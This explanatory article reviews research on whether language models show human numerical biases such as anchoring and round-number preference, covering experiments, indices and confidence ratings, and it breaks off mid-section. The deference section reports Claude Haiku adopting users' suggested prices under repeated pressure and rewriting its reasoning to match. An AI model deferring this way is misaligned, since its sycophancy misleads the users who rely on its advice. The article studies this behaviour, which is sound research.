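# Do Language Models Inherit Human Biases in Numerical Judgment?

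## What would it mean for a language model to inherit a bias about numbers?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people often ask them for numbers, such as the likely cost of a new roof, a mark out of ten for an essay, or the probability that a bill will pass. Developers also use models to grade the output of other models, and they use some of those grades in training.

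People make predictable mistakes when they produce numbers like these, and psychologists have studied those mistakes since the 1970s. Language models learn from what people write, so they may well make the same mistakes. But "the same" can mean several things, and some are much harder to demonstrate than others.

### Four biases in human judgment

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgment to be pulled toward a number they have already seen, called the anchor. A buyer who has just read an asking price of $600,000 tends to value a house more highly than a buyer who read $500,000 for the same house, even if both know that the seller chose the price arbitrarily. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people start from an initial value, adjust it, and stop adjusting too soon.

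People also show round-number preference, which means they report multiples of 5, 10 or 100 more often than the quantity warrants. When asked how long they take to get to work, most commuters will say 20, 30 or 45 minutes, and hardly any will say 23. The habit is often harmless, and speakers can usefully give a round figure to show that they are approximating.

The left-digit effect is the tendency to treat two numbers with different leftmost digits, such as 4.99 and 5.00, as further apart than they are. It explains why shops charge $2.99. Barth, Rutkowski and colleagues note in *Left digit bias in children’s and adults’ paper-and-pencil number line estimation* (2025) that shoppers perceive this price as significantly lower than $3.00 because the leftmost digit has changed.

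Scale insensitivity, also called scope insensitivity or scope neglect, means responding too little to how much of something is at stake. A donor who would give $20 to plant a hundred trees might give only $25 to plant ten thousand.

### How a model produces a number

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Models differ in how they split numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347, which is one token in Meta's Llama 3 family and three tokens (3, 4 and 7) in Google's Gemma 2. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports that, among models with public vocabularies, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-R1 use multi-digit tokens, while Mistral and the Qwen models up to version 2.5 use one token per digit. OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits, according to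 *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software around it then picks either the most likely token or a random one, drawn in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. A model with multi-digit tokens writes 75 in one step. A model with single-digit tokens takes two, so the probability of 75 is the probability of a 7 multiplied by the probability of a 5 after that 7. The first digit is already fixed when the model computes the probabilities for the second.

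Readers see only the token that the software picked. Suppose a model judge, a language model used to grade work, marks essays out of ten. The probabilities below are invented, and the software always picks the most likely score.

| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.40 |
| Essay B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.60 |
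| Essay A, with an unrelated 6 earlier in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 7 | 6.95 |

The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For essay A it is 6 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.45, or 7.40. Essays A and B get the same written mark although the model's probabilities clearly favour A. *TrustJudge* (2025) states the general point mathematically: two different distributions can have the same peak, so a score that records only the peak cannot distinguish them.

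The bottom row of the table matters most for research on bias. The stray 6 lowered the expected score by almost half a point but left the written score unchanged. A researcher who recorded only written scores would conclude that the model was immune to anchoring. The researcher could just as easily overestimate the effect. If the 7 and the 8 had started at 0.48 and 0.47, a shift of a hundredth or two would have changed the written score by a full point.

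Token probabilities are not always available, however. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) could not get the underlying token scores from the commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, or control how randomly the models picked tokens. With such models, a researcher has to ask the same question many times and tally the answers.

The stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given an essay and the words "Mark out of ten:", it continues the way similar texts usually do. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may come from people, automatic checks or another model. Post-training can change the probabilities of number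 tokens, so an assistant's bias may be weaker, stronger or absent in its base model.

Many current assistants also reason before they answer, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens. They may arrive at the number partway through, in which case the final token mostly copies it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured a mild version of this by asking LLM judges for a brief explanation before the score. On a scale of 1 to 9, the typical spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities on one benchmark was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. The narrower spread does not necessarily mean that the model is more certain in any useful sense, because a different explanation might have led to a different score. Only repeated runs would reveal that variation.

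### Resemblance, origin and mechanism

In its weakest sense, "inherit" means that the model errs in the same direction as people do. Researchers can test for this by asking a model the same question with and without the element that biases people, then comparing the answers. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such tests for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In their anchoring test, the model plays a manager who must choose what percentage of a resource to allocate, in steps of ten. One version of the prompt contains no figure, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, not all of them numerical, and found every bias in at least some of the models.

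Such a test can show the direction of an error but not whether the error is as large as people's, because a model whose answers shifted three times as far as people's would also pass. Comparing the sizes requires people to answer the same questions.

A stronger claim, about origin, is that the model learned the error from human text or human ratings. Malberg and colleagues think this likely, since people write the training text, define the instructions and supply the feedback. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) raises the possibility that trying to align models with human preferences itself spreads bias. Both suggestions are plausible, but resemblance alone cannot confirm them, because something other than human error might produce the same pattern. A model with single-digit tokens, for example, has to write the 4 of 4.99 or the 5 of 5.00 before the other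 digits. If it showed a left-digit effect, that order might be the cause. A model could also learn to favor round numbers from text in which nobody had misjudged anything, because writers round on purpose.

To find out where a bias comes from, researchers have to change the training and see whether the bias changes. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) first repeated the same instruction tuning with different random seeds to measure how much a bias varies by chance. They then took two pretrained models and swapped their instruction data. A bias learned from the instruction data would move with that data, but the biases mostly stayed with the pretrained model, so they came mostly from before instruction tuning.

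Even this experiment does not fully isolate the effect of human text, because two pretrained models differ in their architecture and tokenization as well as their training text. A cleaner experiment would train models with the same architecture and tokenization from scratch on different collections of text, but Itzhak and colleagues consider this too expensive to be realistic.

Evidence from prompts is easier to collect. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the summary, the more of it the models displayed, even though the text described it as a bias. This makes it more plausible that models copy biases from their training text, but it doesn't show that they did, since a passage in the prompt affects a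 model far more directly than one training document among billions.

The strongest claim is that the error arises in the model by a process similar to the one in people. To test this, a researcher needs a theory of the human process that predicts something beyond the error itself, and then has to check whether models show it too. Sun and colleagues did this for shopping, using a theory from economics in which a buyer first classifies a purchase as a treat or a routine errand and then weighs price and quality accordingly. For example, jam from a farm shop is a treat, so the buyer gives more weight to quality and less to price.

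The results partly matched the theory. All twelve models were more likely to choose the premium product when the context suggested a treat, and the average model was more than twice as likely. But among the ten models whose token scores were available, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both the expected drop in sensitivity to price and the expected rise in sensitivity to quality. Context mattered most where the category was unclear, which is consistent with the theory's filing step.

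Other work has found similar gaps. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that when models learn from the results of repeated choices, their overall choices look human but arise from a strong bias towards the most recent outcomes that is weaker in people. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models told to act like humans could reproduce biases accurately, but in most cases missed how mental load alters those biases in people.

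None of these studies deals specifically with numerical estimates, but the same reasoning applies to estimates. If people anchor because they adjust too little from a starting point, then evidence that a model anchors for the same reason should include not just an estimate that shifts toward the anchor, but also some sign of starting and adjusting, either in the model's written working or in its internal computations.

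How much of this matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who relies on a model's forecasts mainly needs to know which way they err and by how much. A developer who hopes to remove a bias by changing the training data needs to know where the bias came from. Psychologists who want to use models in place of human subjects need to know the mechanism behind the bias, as does anyone who expects a remedy that works on people to work on a model.

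### When a shift counts as a bias

Bias is systematic error, meaning error that leans in one direction, and identifying it requires a standard for the correct answer. A changed answer alone does not show bias, because the model may be responding properly to new information, as a doctor does when revising a diagnosis after a blood test.

The simplest standard for judging bias is a known true value. A researcher could ask a model for the lengths of a hundred rivers and compare its answers with an atlas. If the answers are too high about as often as too low, and by similar amounts, the model is inaccurate but not biased. A preference for round numbers is also easy to check against true values. When the last digits of the true values are evenly spread, about one in five values is a multiple of 5, so a model that answers in multiples of 5 two-thirds of the time has a clear preference. But many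 of the numbers people want from models, such as a mark for an essay, have no true value to compare against.

Logical constraints between answers can reveal errors even when every true value is unknown. For example, the probability that a war ends by June cannot exceed the probability that it ends by December. Similarly, if a model puts the chance of a breakdown at 10% in any one month, with each month independent of the rest, it should put the chance of at least one breakdown in a year at 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. An answer of 15% is far too insensitive to the length of time, whatever the real risk. Constraints on how much someone should value something are looser. The thousandth tree may matter less to a donor than the first, so giving less than ten times as much for ten times the trees is not in itself a mistake, though giving nothing extra is harder to defend. Answers that are consistent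 with each other can still all be wrong.

The clearest test for anchoring uses a cue that is irrelevant by design. Tversky and Kahneman took their anchors from a wheel of fortune that they spun in front of the participants. Since the wheel carries no information about the question, any shift in estimates towards its number is an error, which researchers can identify without knowing the right answer.

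However, the number's irrelevance must be clear to whoever answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes an objection to research on human bias: people may understand a task differently from the way the experimenter meant it. The objection also has some force for models. When a prompt asks a manager whether to allocate more than 87%, a model could reasonably take the figure as a hint about what the company expects. Most numbers in real prompts are there for a reason, so a good assistant wouldn't ignore them. A prompt that explicitly says the number is random is a better test.

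Scholars still disagree about how harmful a tendency must be to count as a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "bias" can be a neutral description or a criticism. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman wrongly treat every bias as an error, when some help people judge well. In numerical judgment, the harm depends heavily on which numbers the bias affects. Rounding a forecast from 52% to 50% makes it hardly any worse, but rounding from 2% to zero treats a rare event as impossible.

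## Do irrelevant numbers in the prompt shift a model's estimates?

Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

The essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* recounts that Tversky and Kahneman offered people payoffs for accuracy, but the anchoring effect did not shrink. It also describes an experiment in which people seem to have supplied their own anchors. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512 for the product, while students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The researchers had expected students to multiply the first few numbers and adjust upward from there. The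 correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little.

### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index puts results like these on a common scale. The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. Estimates rose by about a third of a point for every extra point on the wheel.

Some researchers use a version based on logarithms, which compares ratios instead of differences. Suppose the true answer is 300 and the anchors are 450 and 200, which are the truth multiplied and divided by 1.5. A model answers 330 after the high anchor and 290 after the low one. The log index is then

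ln(330/290) / ln(450/200) = 0.129 / 0.811 ≈ 0.16.

The ordinary index is also 0.16 here (40/250). The two versions differ more when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 100 and 200, the ordinary index is 0.10 and the log index is 0.15.

Both versions of the index measure how much the anchor shifts the answer, not how accurate the answer is. A model that answers 5,000 after both anchors gets an index of 0, even if the correct answer is 300.

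### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

In an early test, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge found no sign that irrelevant numbers pulled the estimates of OpenAI's GPT-3 toward them. GPT-3 might have memorized the answers to the usual trivia questions, so they asked it for the length of random strings of punctuation marks instead. The prompts were short pieces of computer code. In one version, the code set a variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90) and then asked for the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters. The estimates averaged 41.5 after a small number and 41.3 after a large one. In another version, the prompt first showed a different string and its length. The estimates were then higher after short strings (45.8 on average) than after long ones (42.0), the opposite of the expected effect.

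This is only weak evidence that GPT-3 was immune. Tversky and Kahneman asked their participants to make a comparison with the anchor, but the code contained no instruction to compare the string with the anchor. Shaki and colleagues also recorded only the most likely answer to each prompt, which can stay the same even when the underlying probabilities shift. Still, they averaged over 840 prompts in each version, so they would probably have noticed a large effect.

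Design choices like these can determine the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses 2,430 versions of a single anchoring test to show that researchers who pick different versions can reach different conclusions about whether models anchor at all. The versions cover nine models and vary the background instructions, the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt delivers it, the question and the treatment of outliers.

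Most later studies restored the comparison question. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built SynAnchors, a benchmark of 100 questions. Sixty of them follow the classic procedure. In one, the model is asked how many fjords Norway has and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. After it replies "Higher" or "Lower", a second prompt requests the number itself. The other 40 have no comparison. They open with a stray number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", followed by a question about something unrelated, such as the weight of a pelican.

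Huang and colleagues generally asked each model each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as showing anchoring if the difference between the high and low conditions was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. They say the index usually falls between 0.4 and 0.6 in people. For the stray-number questions, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the answers without the number. The table shows seven of their eleven models.

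| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions with anchoring | Stray-number questions with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

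The stronger models' estimates shifted less, and the two reasoning models had the lowest indices. Those two are also very large, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of size. The stray numbers matter most for this section's question because they are clearly irrelevant. A number from a slot machine, for example, carries no information about pelicans. Stray numbers often shifted the smallest models' estimates but had much less effect on those of the best models.

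These figures may overstate the problem. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, so a shift away from the anchor counts as much as a shift toward it. Their measure for stray numbers also ignores direction. They deliberately chose questions that were unfamiliar to the models and tended to elicit anchoring, so the percentages do not show how often anchoring happens in ordinary use.

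Studies of written answers can also miss smaller shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured these probabilities directly in six small open models, the largest being Llama 2 7B. Each prompt reported a number from a wheel or something similar, asked whether a percentage was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the probability-weighted average. The main analysis left out the famous question about African countries, which the models might have seen in training, and used questions about Asian countries, French-speaking countries and so on.

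The higher anchor raised the average in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and prompt, but the size of the increase varied widely. On the share of South American countries, replacing a 10 with a 65 raised Gemma 2B's average from 23% to 52% but Phi-2's only from 31% to 33%. The median shift across the six models was 7.17 points, an index of about 0.13, compared with 20 points among Tversky and Kahneman's participants. Valencia-Clavijo points out that the two shifts are not directly comparable, because the human one comes from many people answering a single question. Such small models can also be erratic. On the original question about African countries, Llama 2 7B's average rose from 0.1% to 63%, a jump larger than the gap between the anchors.

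Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor itself contributed. The method divides the prompt into four parts (the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor) and runs all 16 combinations of including or omitting each part. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to combinations of the other parts. These contributions often did not match the shifts in the estimates. GPT-Neo's estimates always rose with the higher anchor, yet the higher anchor usually made a smaller contribution than the lower one. This can happen because the score averages over all 101 possible answers, so it mostly reflects whether the anchor made percentages in general more likely, rather than which percentages became more likely.

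Anchoring has more practical importance in negotiation. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate as buyer and seller over 161 items from Craigslist listings. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They ran 322 negotiations per condition with each of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B.

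Sellers told to open high got higher prices with all four models. With GPT-4o on both sides, the average final price rose by about a quarter of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices. With Llama 3, it rose by more than 40% of that gap. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. A seller without special instructions opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while one told to open high started at $2,750 and got $2,450. Warning the buyer about the tactic lowered prices somewhat, but they stayed above those in ordinary negotiations.

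Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less prone to anchoring, but their results only partly support this. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less to the high opening offer than Qwen2.5 did. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost as much as GPT-4o without a warning, and did better only when warned about the seller's tactic.

### When the number is evidence

In a real market, though, an opening price is relevant because buyers can learn something from it about what the seller will accept. The instruction to open high may also have made the sellers bargain harder throughout, which would raise prices even if buyers gave no special weight to the first offer.

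The same objection applies to much of the research on anchoring, since a number in a prompt is often a reasonable hint. The philosopher David Thorstad's "vindicatory approach" to apparent biases in general is to look for a way in which a behavior makes sense before calling it irrational.

Suppose a model would answer *m* by itself, and the prompt contains a number *a*. A sensible way to combine them is a weighted average, (1 − *w*)*m* + *wa*, where *w* depends on how reliable the source of *a* is compared with the model's own judgment. If a high and a low version of *a* come from the same source, the two answers differ by *w* times the gap between the two numbers. The anchoring index is that difference divided by the gap, so it equals *w*. An index of 0.4 means that the model gave the number 40% of the weight. That may be too little for a figure from a well-informed colleague, but a number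 from a roulette wheel should get no weight at all.

An index therefore cannot show bias unless the experimenter knows how much weight the model should have given the number. One solution is to keep the number and change only its label. The right weight is zero if the number is labeled as the output of a random generator, but some weight is reasonable if it is labeled as coming from a reliable source.

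### The newest models

In late 2026, Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested new models alongside two from 2025, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b. The closest precedent Jhang cites is AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several pathways in the prompt.

Jhang's anchoring experiment used 50 factual questions with numerical answers, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, as in the worked example above. Some prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Another prompt had no anchor. Jhang calculated the log index for each question and each label.

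Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran with its reasoning turned off, had an average index of about 0.95 for numbers labeled as random. If the truth were 300, an index that high would mean answers of roughly 440 after an anchor of 450 and 204 after an anchor of 200. The model more or less repeated the number it was given, which goes well beyond the partial pull seen in people.

The pull was much weaker in the larger models. The index for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was about 0.04, equivalent to answers of about 305 and 295. Jhang also describes the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as small. For gpt-oss-120b and Sonnet 5.5, the pull was not statistically significantly above zero, though this does not rule out a pull.

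An anchor can hardly move a model that already knows the answer, because the model has no need to estimate. Jhang checked for this in a preliminary round of ten questions, which flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both of its reasoning settings). Jhang therefore dropped the planned significance tests for those models and reported their anchoring results only descriptively. Huang and colleagues had picked the SynAnchors questions partly because language models did not know the answers. Trivia questions seem to be a poor test of anchoring in frontier models, and they will get worse as the models learn more.

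Knowing the answer also doesn't always make a model resist an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier behavioral work in which models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, and give way when they were unsure but right.

The small indices for the newest models suggest that an explicitly random number has little effect on a strong model's answer to a factual question. They are much weaker evidence about estimates of a price, a forecast or a mark for an essay, where the model has no fact to recall.

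### A price with no right answer

Pricing is a better test in this respect. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as pricing strategists and recommend a launch price for a premium cotton T-shirt. The prompt gave the production cost of $12 per shirt, the target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. Without any suggestion, Haiku's median recommendation was $65 and GPT-5.4 Mini's was $58.

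Cohen and Hage-Youssef then added one sentence saying someone had suggested a particular price. They varied the price from $10 to $1,000 and the source from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, and ran each combination 300 times. Across all their experiments, they collected more than 350,000 recommendations.

Their results convert easily to anchoring indices. The table compares the average recommendation after a low suggestion with the average after a matching high one, with all seven sources combined.

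| Suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and above the usual price | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Plausible suggestions had large effects. GPT-5.4 Mini gave more than twice as much weight to a price mentioned in a single sentence as to its own judgment. Both models became much less responsive as the suggestions became harder to justify, as the vindicatory approach would predict, because a consultant who proposes selling a shirt below cost has shown poor judgment about pricing.

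The source of the suggested number also mattered. When the suggestion was 20% above or below Haiku's usual price, Haiku's index was 0.63 if the number came from McKinsey and 0.30 if it came from an intern. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 0.81 and 0.52. A model that merely drifted toward any nearby number would shift equally for both sources, though it is debatable whether an intern's suggestion deserves a weight of 0.3 when the prompt already contained the relevant facts.

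Some of GPT-5.4 Mini's behavior is harder to defend. When an intern suggested $1,000 for a T-shirt, the model's average recommendation rose by $7.89, but when McKinsey suggested the same price, it rose by only $2.81. A good adviser would ignore both suggestions, and certainly wouldn't give the intern's more weight. When the intern suggested $58, the model's own typical price, its average rose to about $63. This can't be anchoring, because the average moved away from the suggested number. Something about the added sentence seems to have raised the price regardless of the number in it. The index removes such a shift if it is equally large after the high and low suggestions. A comparison of one anchor with no anchor would have included it in the measured effect.

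Cohen and Hage-Youssef also repeated the experiment with less information in the prompt, either replacing exact costs with ranges or removing the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers. The models' responses to suggestions stayed largely the same. If the models had been weighing the suggestion against their own analysis, they might have relied on it more when they had less to analyze, so this result is some evidence that they weren't. However, the prompts still included competitors' prices, which may have been enough information for that analysis.

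The study has two limitations. None of the seven sources was a random device, so no condition used a number that the models clearly should have ignored, though the $1,000 suggestions come closest. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also originally tested a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little or no systematic response to the suggested price or its source. They left it out of the later analysis because its answers were unreliable, but the other two models still may not be typical.

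### Anchoring or deference?

A model might also move toward a number because it is trying to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In a table of averages, this can look just like anchoring. But sycophancy requires a person with an opinion to agree with, while an anchor should shift estimates even if nobody believes in it, as the number from the wheel of fortune did.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef's second experiment seems to have produced mostly deference. This time the model gave its recommendation first. The user then asked whether it was sure and said someone had suggested a different price. If the model did not adopt that price, the user repeated the suggestion up to four more times, more assertively each time.

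Haiku often switched to a suggested price after a single challenge. When the first prompt suggested $78, only 15% of its recommendations matched that price exactly, compared with 97.5% after one message challenging it with the same price. For $100, the share rose from about 0.1% to 64%. Haiku's stated reasons also changed to fit the new price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a new brand. After being told that an intern preferred $160, it recommended exactly $160 and described the shirt as a luxury product.

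GPT-5.4 Mini was less easily swayed than Haiku. It adopted the equivalent suggestion, $70, in 32% of conversations after one challenge, and it never adopted $160, even after five challenges. Haiku eventually adopted $160 in 83% of conversations but $10 in only 13%. Neither model ever adopted $1,000.

At $100 and $160, nearly all of Haiku's answers after a challenge either matched the suggestion or stayed within $2 of the original recommendation. Anchoring in the usual sense should produce answers between the two. The average did fall between them, so a researcher who looked only at the average might well have called this anchoring, even though hardly any individual answers fell there.

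Every challenge restated the suggested price, so the experiment does not show how far "Are you sure?" alone would have moved the models. The source of the suggestion made little difference to Haiku after a challenge, which suggests that the pressure itself caused much of the shift.

Deference to the user cannot explain everything. Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that anchoring in GPT models persisted when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor. A model that was only deferring to the user would have followed that instruction. Numbers from a slot machine or a random generator also shifted the estimates of many of the small models in SynAnchors and of Qwen3-8B in Jhang's study, even though nobody endorses such numbers. When the number comes from another judge, as with the earlier scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), both explanations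 remain possible.

The evidence on the strongest current models is incomplete. Jhang labeled numbers as random but asked questions that some of the models could answer from memory. Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked a question with no memorized answer to recall, but they used smaller models and presented every number with someone's endorsement. Showing frontier models an explicitly random number and then asking them for prices or forecasts would test anchoring much more directly than either study did.

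## Do models favour round numbers?

People use round numbers far more often than the numbers next to them. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of speech and writing from the late twentieth century. The number 100 appeared 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101.

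People round partly to signal that they are approximating. A driver who reads that a stop sign is 100 meters ahead does not expect it at exactly that distance, but "103 meters" would suggest that somebody had measured. The linguist Krifka states as a general principle that people tend to interpret round number words as approximate when they are used for measurement. Speakers can use a round figure when they don't know the exact number, or when they know it but think the listener doesn't need it.

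Rounding also saves effort. *Psychological AI* describes an experiment in which people read news articles containing either exact or rounded figures. Those who read the rounded figures later recalled numbers closer to the exact ones than did people who had read the exact figures. *Video in Survey Interviews*, however, treats answers that end in 0 or 5 as a sign of less thoughtful responding. Round numbers are also easier to think of because people see them often, for example in packs of ten and fiftieth anniversaries.

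People strongly favour round numbers. In *Does survey mode matter?*, 64% of the harvest quantities that Indian farmers reported ended in 0 or 5, compared with 20% if last digits were evenly spread. In *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, where players divided 50 shekels, at least 82% of choices were multiples of 5, compared with about 22% by chance. *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds* found that people who stated a number, as language models almost always have to, gave rounder and less varied estimates than people who marked a point on a scale.

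### Stated confidence

The most detailed evidence on models concerns stated confidence, the probability a model gives that its answer is right. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models 3,136 questions from three datasets covering general knowledge, mathematical word problems and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

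| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with that value | Share with the three commonest values | Accuracy at the most common value | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 71% | 68% |
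| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 79% | 78% |

The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Between 89% and 97% of their answers were multiples of 5, compared with 21% if they had used every value equally often.

Gemini gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100%, and 79% of those were right. It was right on 78% of all the questions, so an answer marked 100% was hardly more likely to be right than any other. Rounding can explain little of the gap between 100% confidence and 79% accuracy, since rounding to the nearest 5 moves a number by at most 2.5 points. The rest is overconfidence, which a model could show just as much with unrounded numbers like 98.3%.

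Dai and Wang summarize the clustering with entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a good guesser would need to identify the model's answer. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely values has 2 bits. A model that used all 101 values equally often would have 6.66 bits. Dai and Wang report 0.95 bits for Gemini and 1.88 bits for Llama 4 Maverick, the least predictable of the six models.

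Those entropies are somewhat too low to fit the shares in the table. If Gemini gave one value 68.4% of the time and its three most common values 92.1% of the time, its entropy must be at least 1.37 bits. The entropies given for all six models are below the minimums implied by their shares. The corrected minimums range from about 1.4 to 2.0 bits, so the models still conveyed very little of the information the scale allows.

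The clustering persists when the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities rather than always picking the most likely one. When Dai and Wang tested this, 88% of GPT-5.2's answers to the general-knowledge questions were still multiples of 5, down from 94%. In Llama 4 Maverick, multiples of 5 accounted for 92% of the probability among the most likely number tokens.

### Changing the response scale

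Confidence is useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. To measure this, Dai and Wang borrowed a statistic called meta-d′ from research on human perception. First they chose a threshold, such as 90% of the way up the response scale. Let *H* be the share of right answers with confidence above the threshold and *F* the share of wrong answers above it. Then

meta-d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

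where z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If confidence carries no information, right and wrong answers clear the threshold equally often and meta-d′ is 0.

Dai and Wang compared five response scales, adding an older model, Llama 3 8B, to the original six. Meta-d′ averaged 1.34 on a scale of 0 to 5, 1.45 on 0 to 10, 1.59 on 0 to 20, 1.49 on 0 to 50 and 1.51 on 0 to 100. Every model did best on 0 to 20, and accuracy on the questions barely changed across scales.

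The improvement over the 0 to 100 scale was small. Gemini's meta-d′, for example, rose from 1.42 to 1.52. If 31% of wrong answers cleared a given confidence threshold, that rise would increase the share of right answers clearing it from 82% to 85%.

The models spread their answers more widely over the shorter scale. It is a little surprising that this scale helped, because its 21 points correspond to the 21 multiples of 5 between 0 and 100, and a model rounding to the nearest 5 could already make the same distinctions on the longer scale. On 0 to 100, however, just three values made up 85% of GPT-5.2's answers.

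The 90% threshold is one reason for caution about the size and cause of the benefit. Only one value on a 0 to 10 scale is more than 90% of the way up, compared with two on a 0 to 20 scale and ten on a 0 to 100 scale. Some of the difference between scales may therefore reflect where the threshold falls on each.

A second inconsistency involves AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. But if its accuracy was 79% at a confidence of 100 and 78% overall, its AUROC could not be above about 0.6, because most comparisons would be ties or close to random. The counts of how often each confidence value appeared are simpler and deserve more trust than the measures of how well confidence predicted correct answers.

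Dai and Wang also tried irregular ranges, whose ends are not round numbers, to see whether models would still choose round values. About one in five values on these ranges is a multiple of 5.

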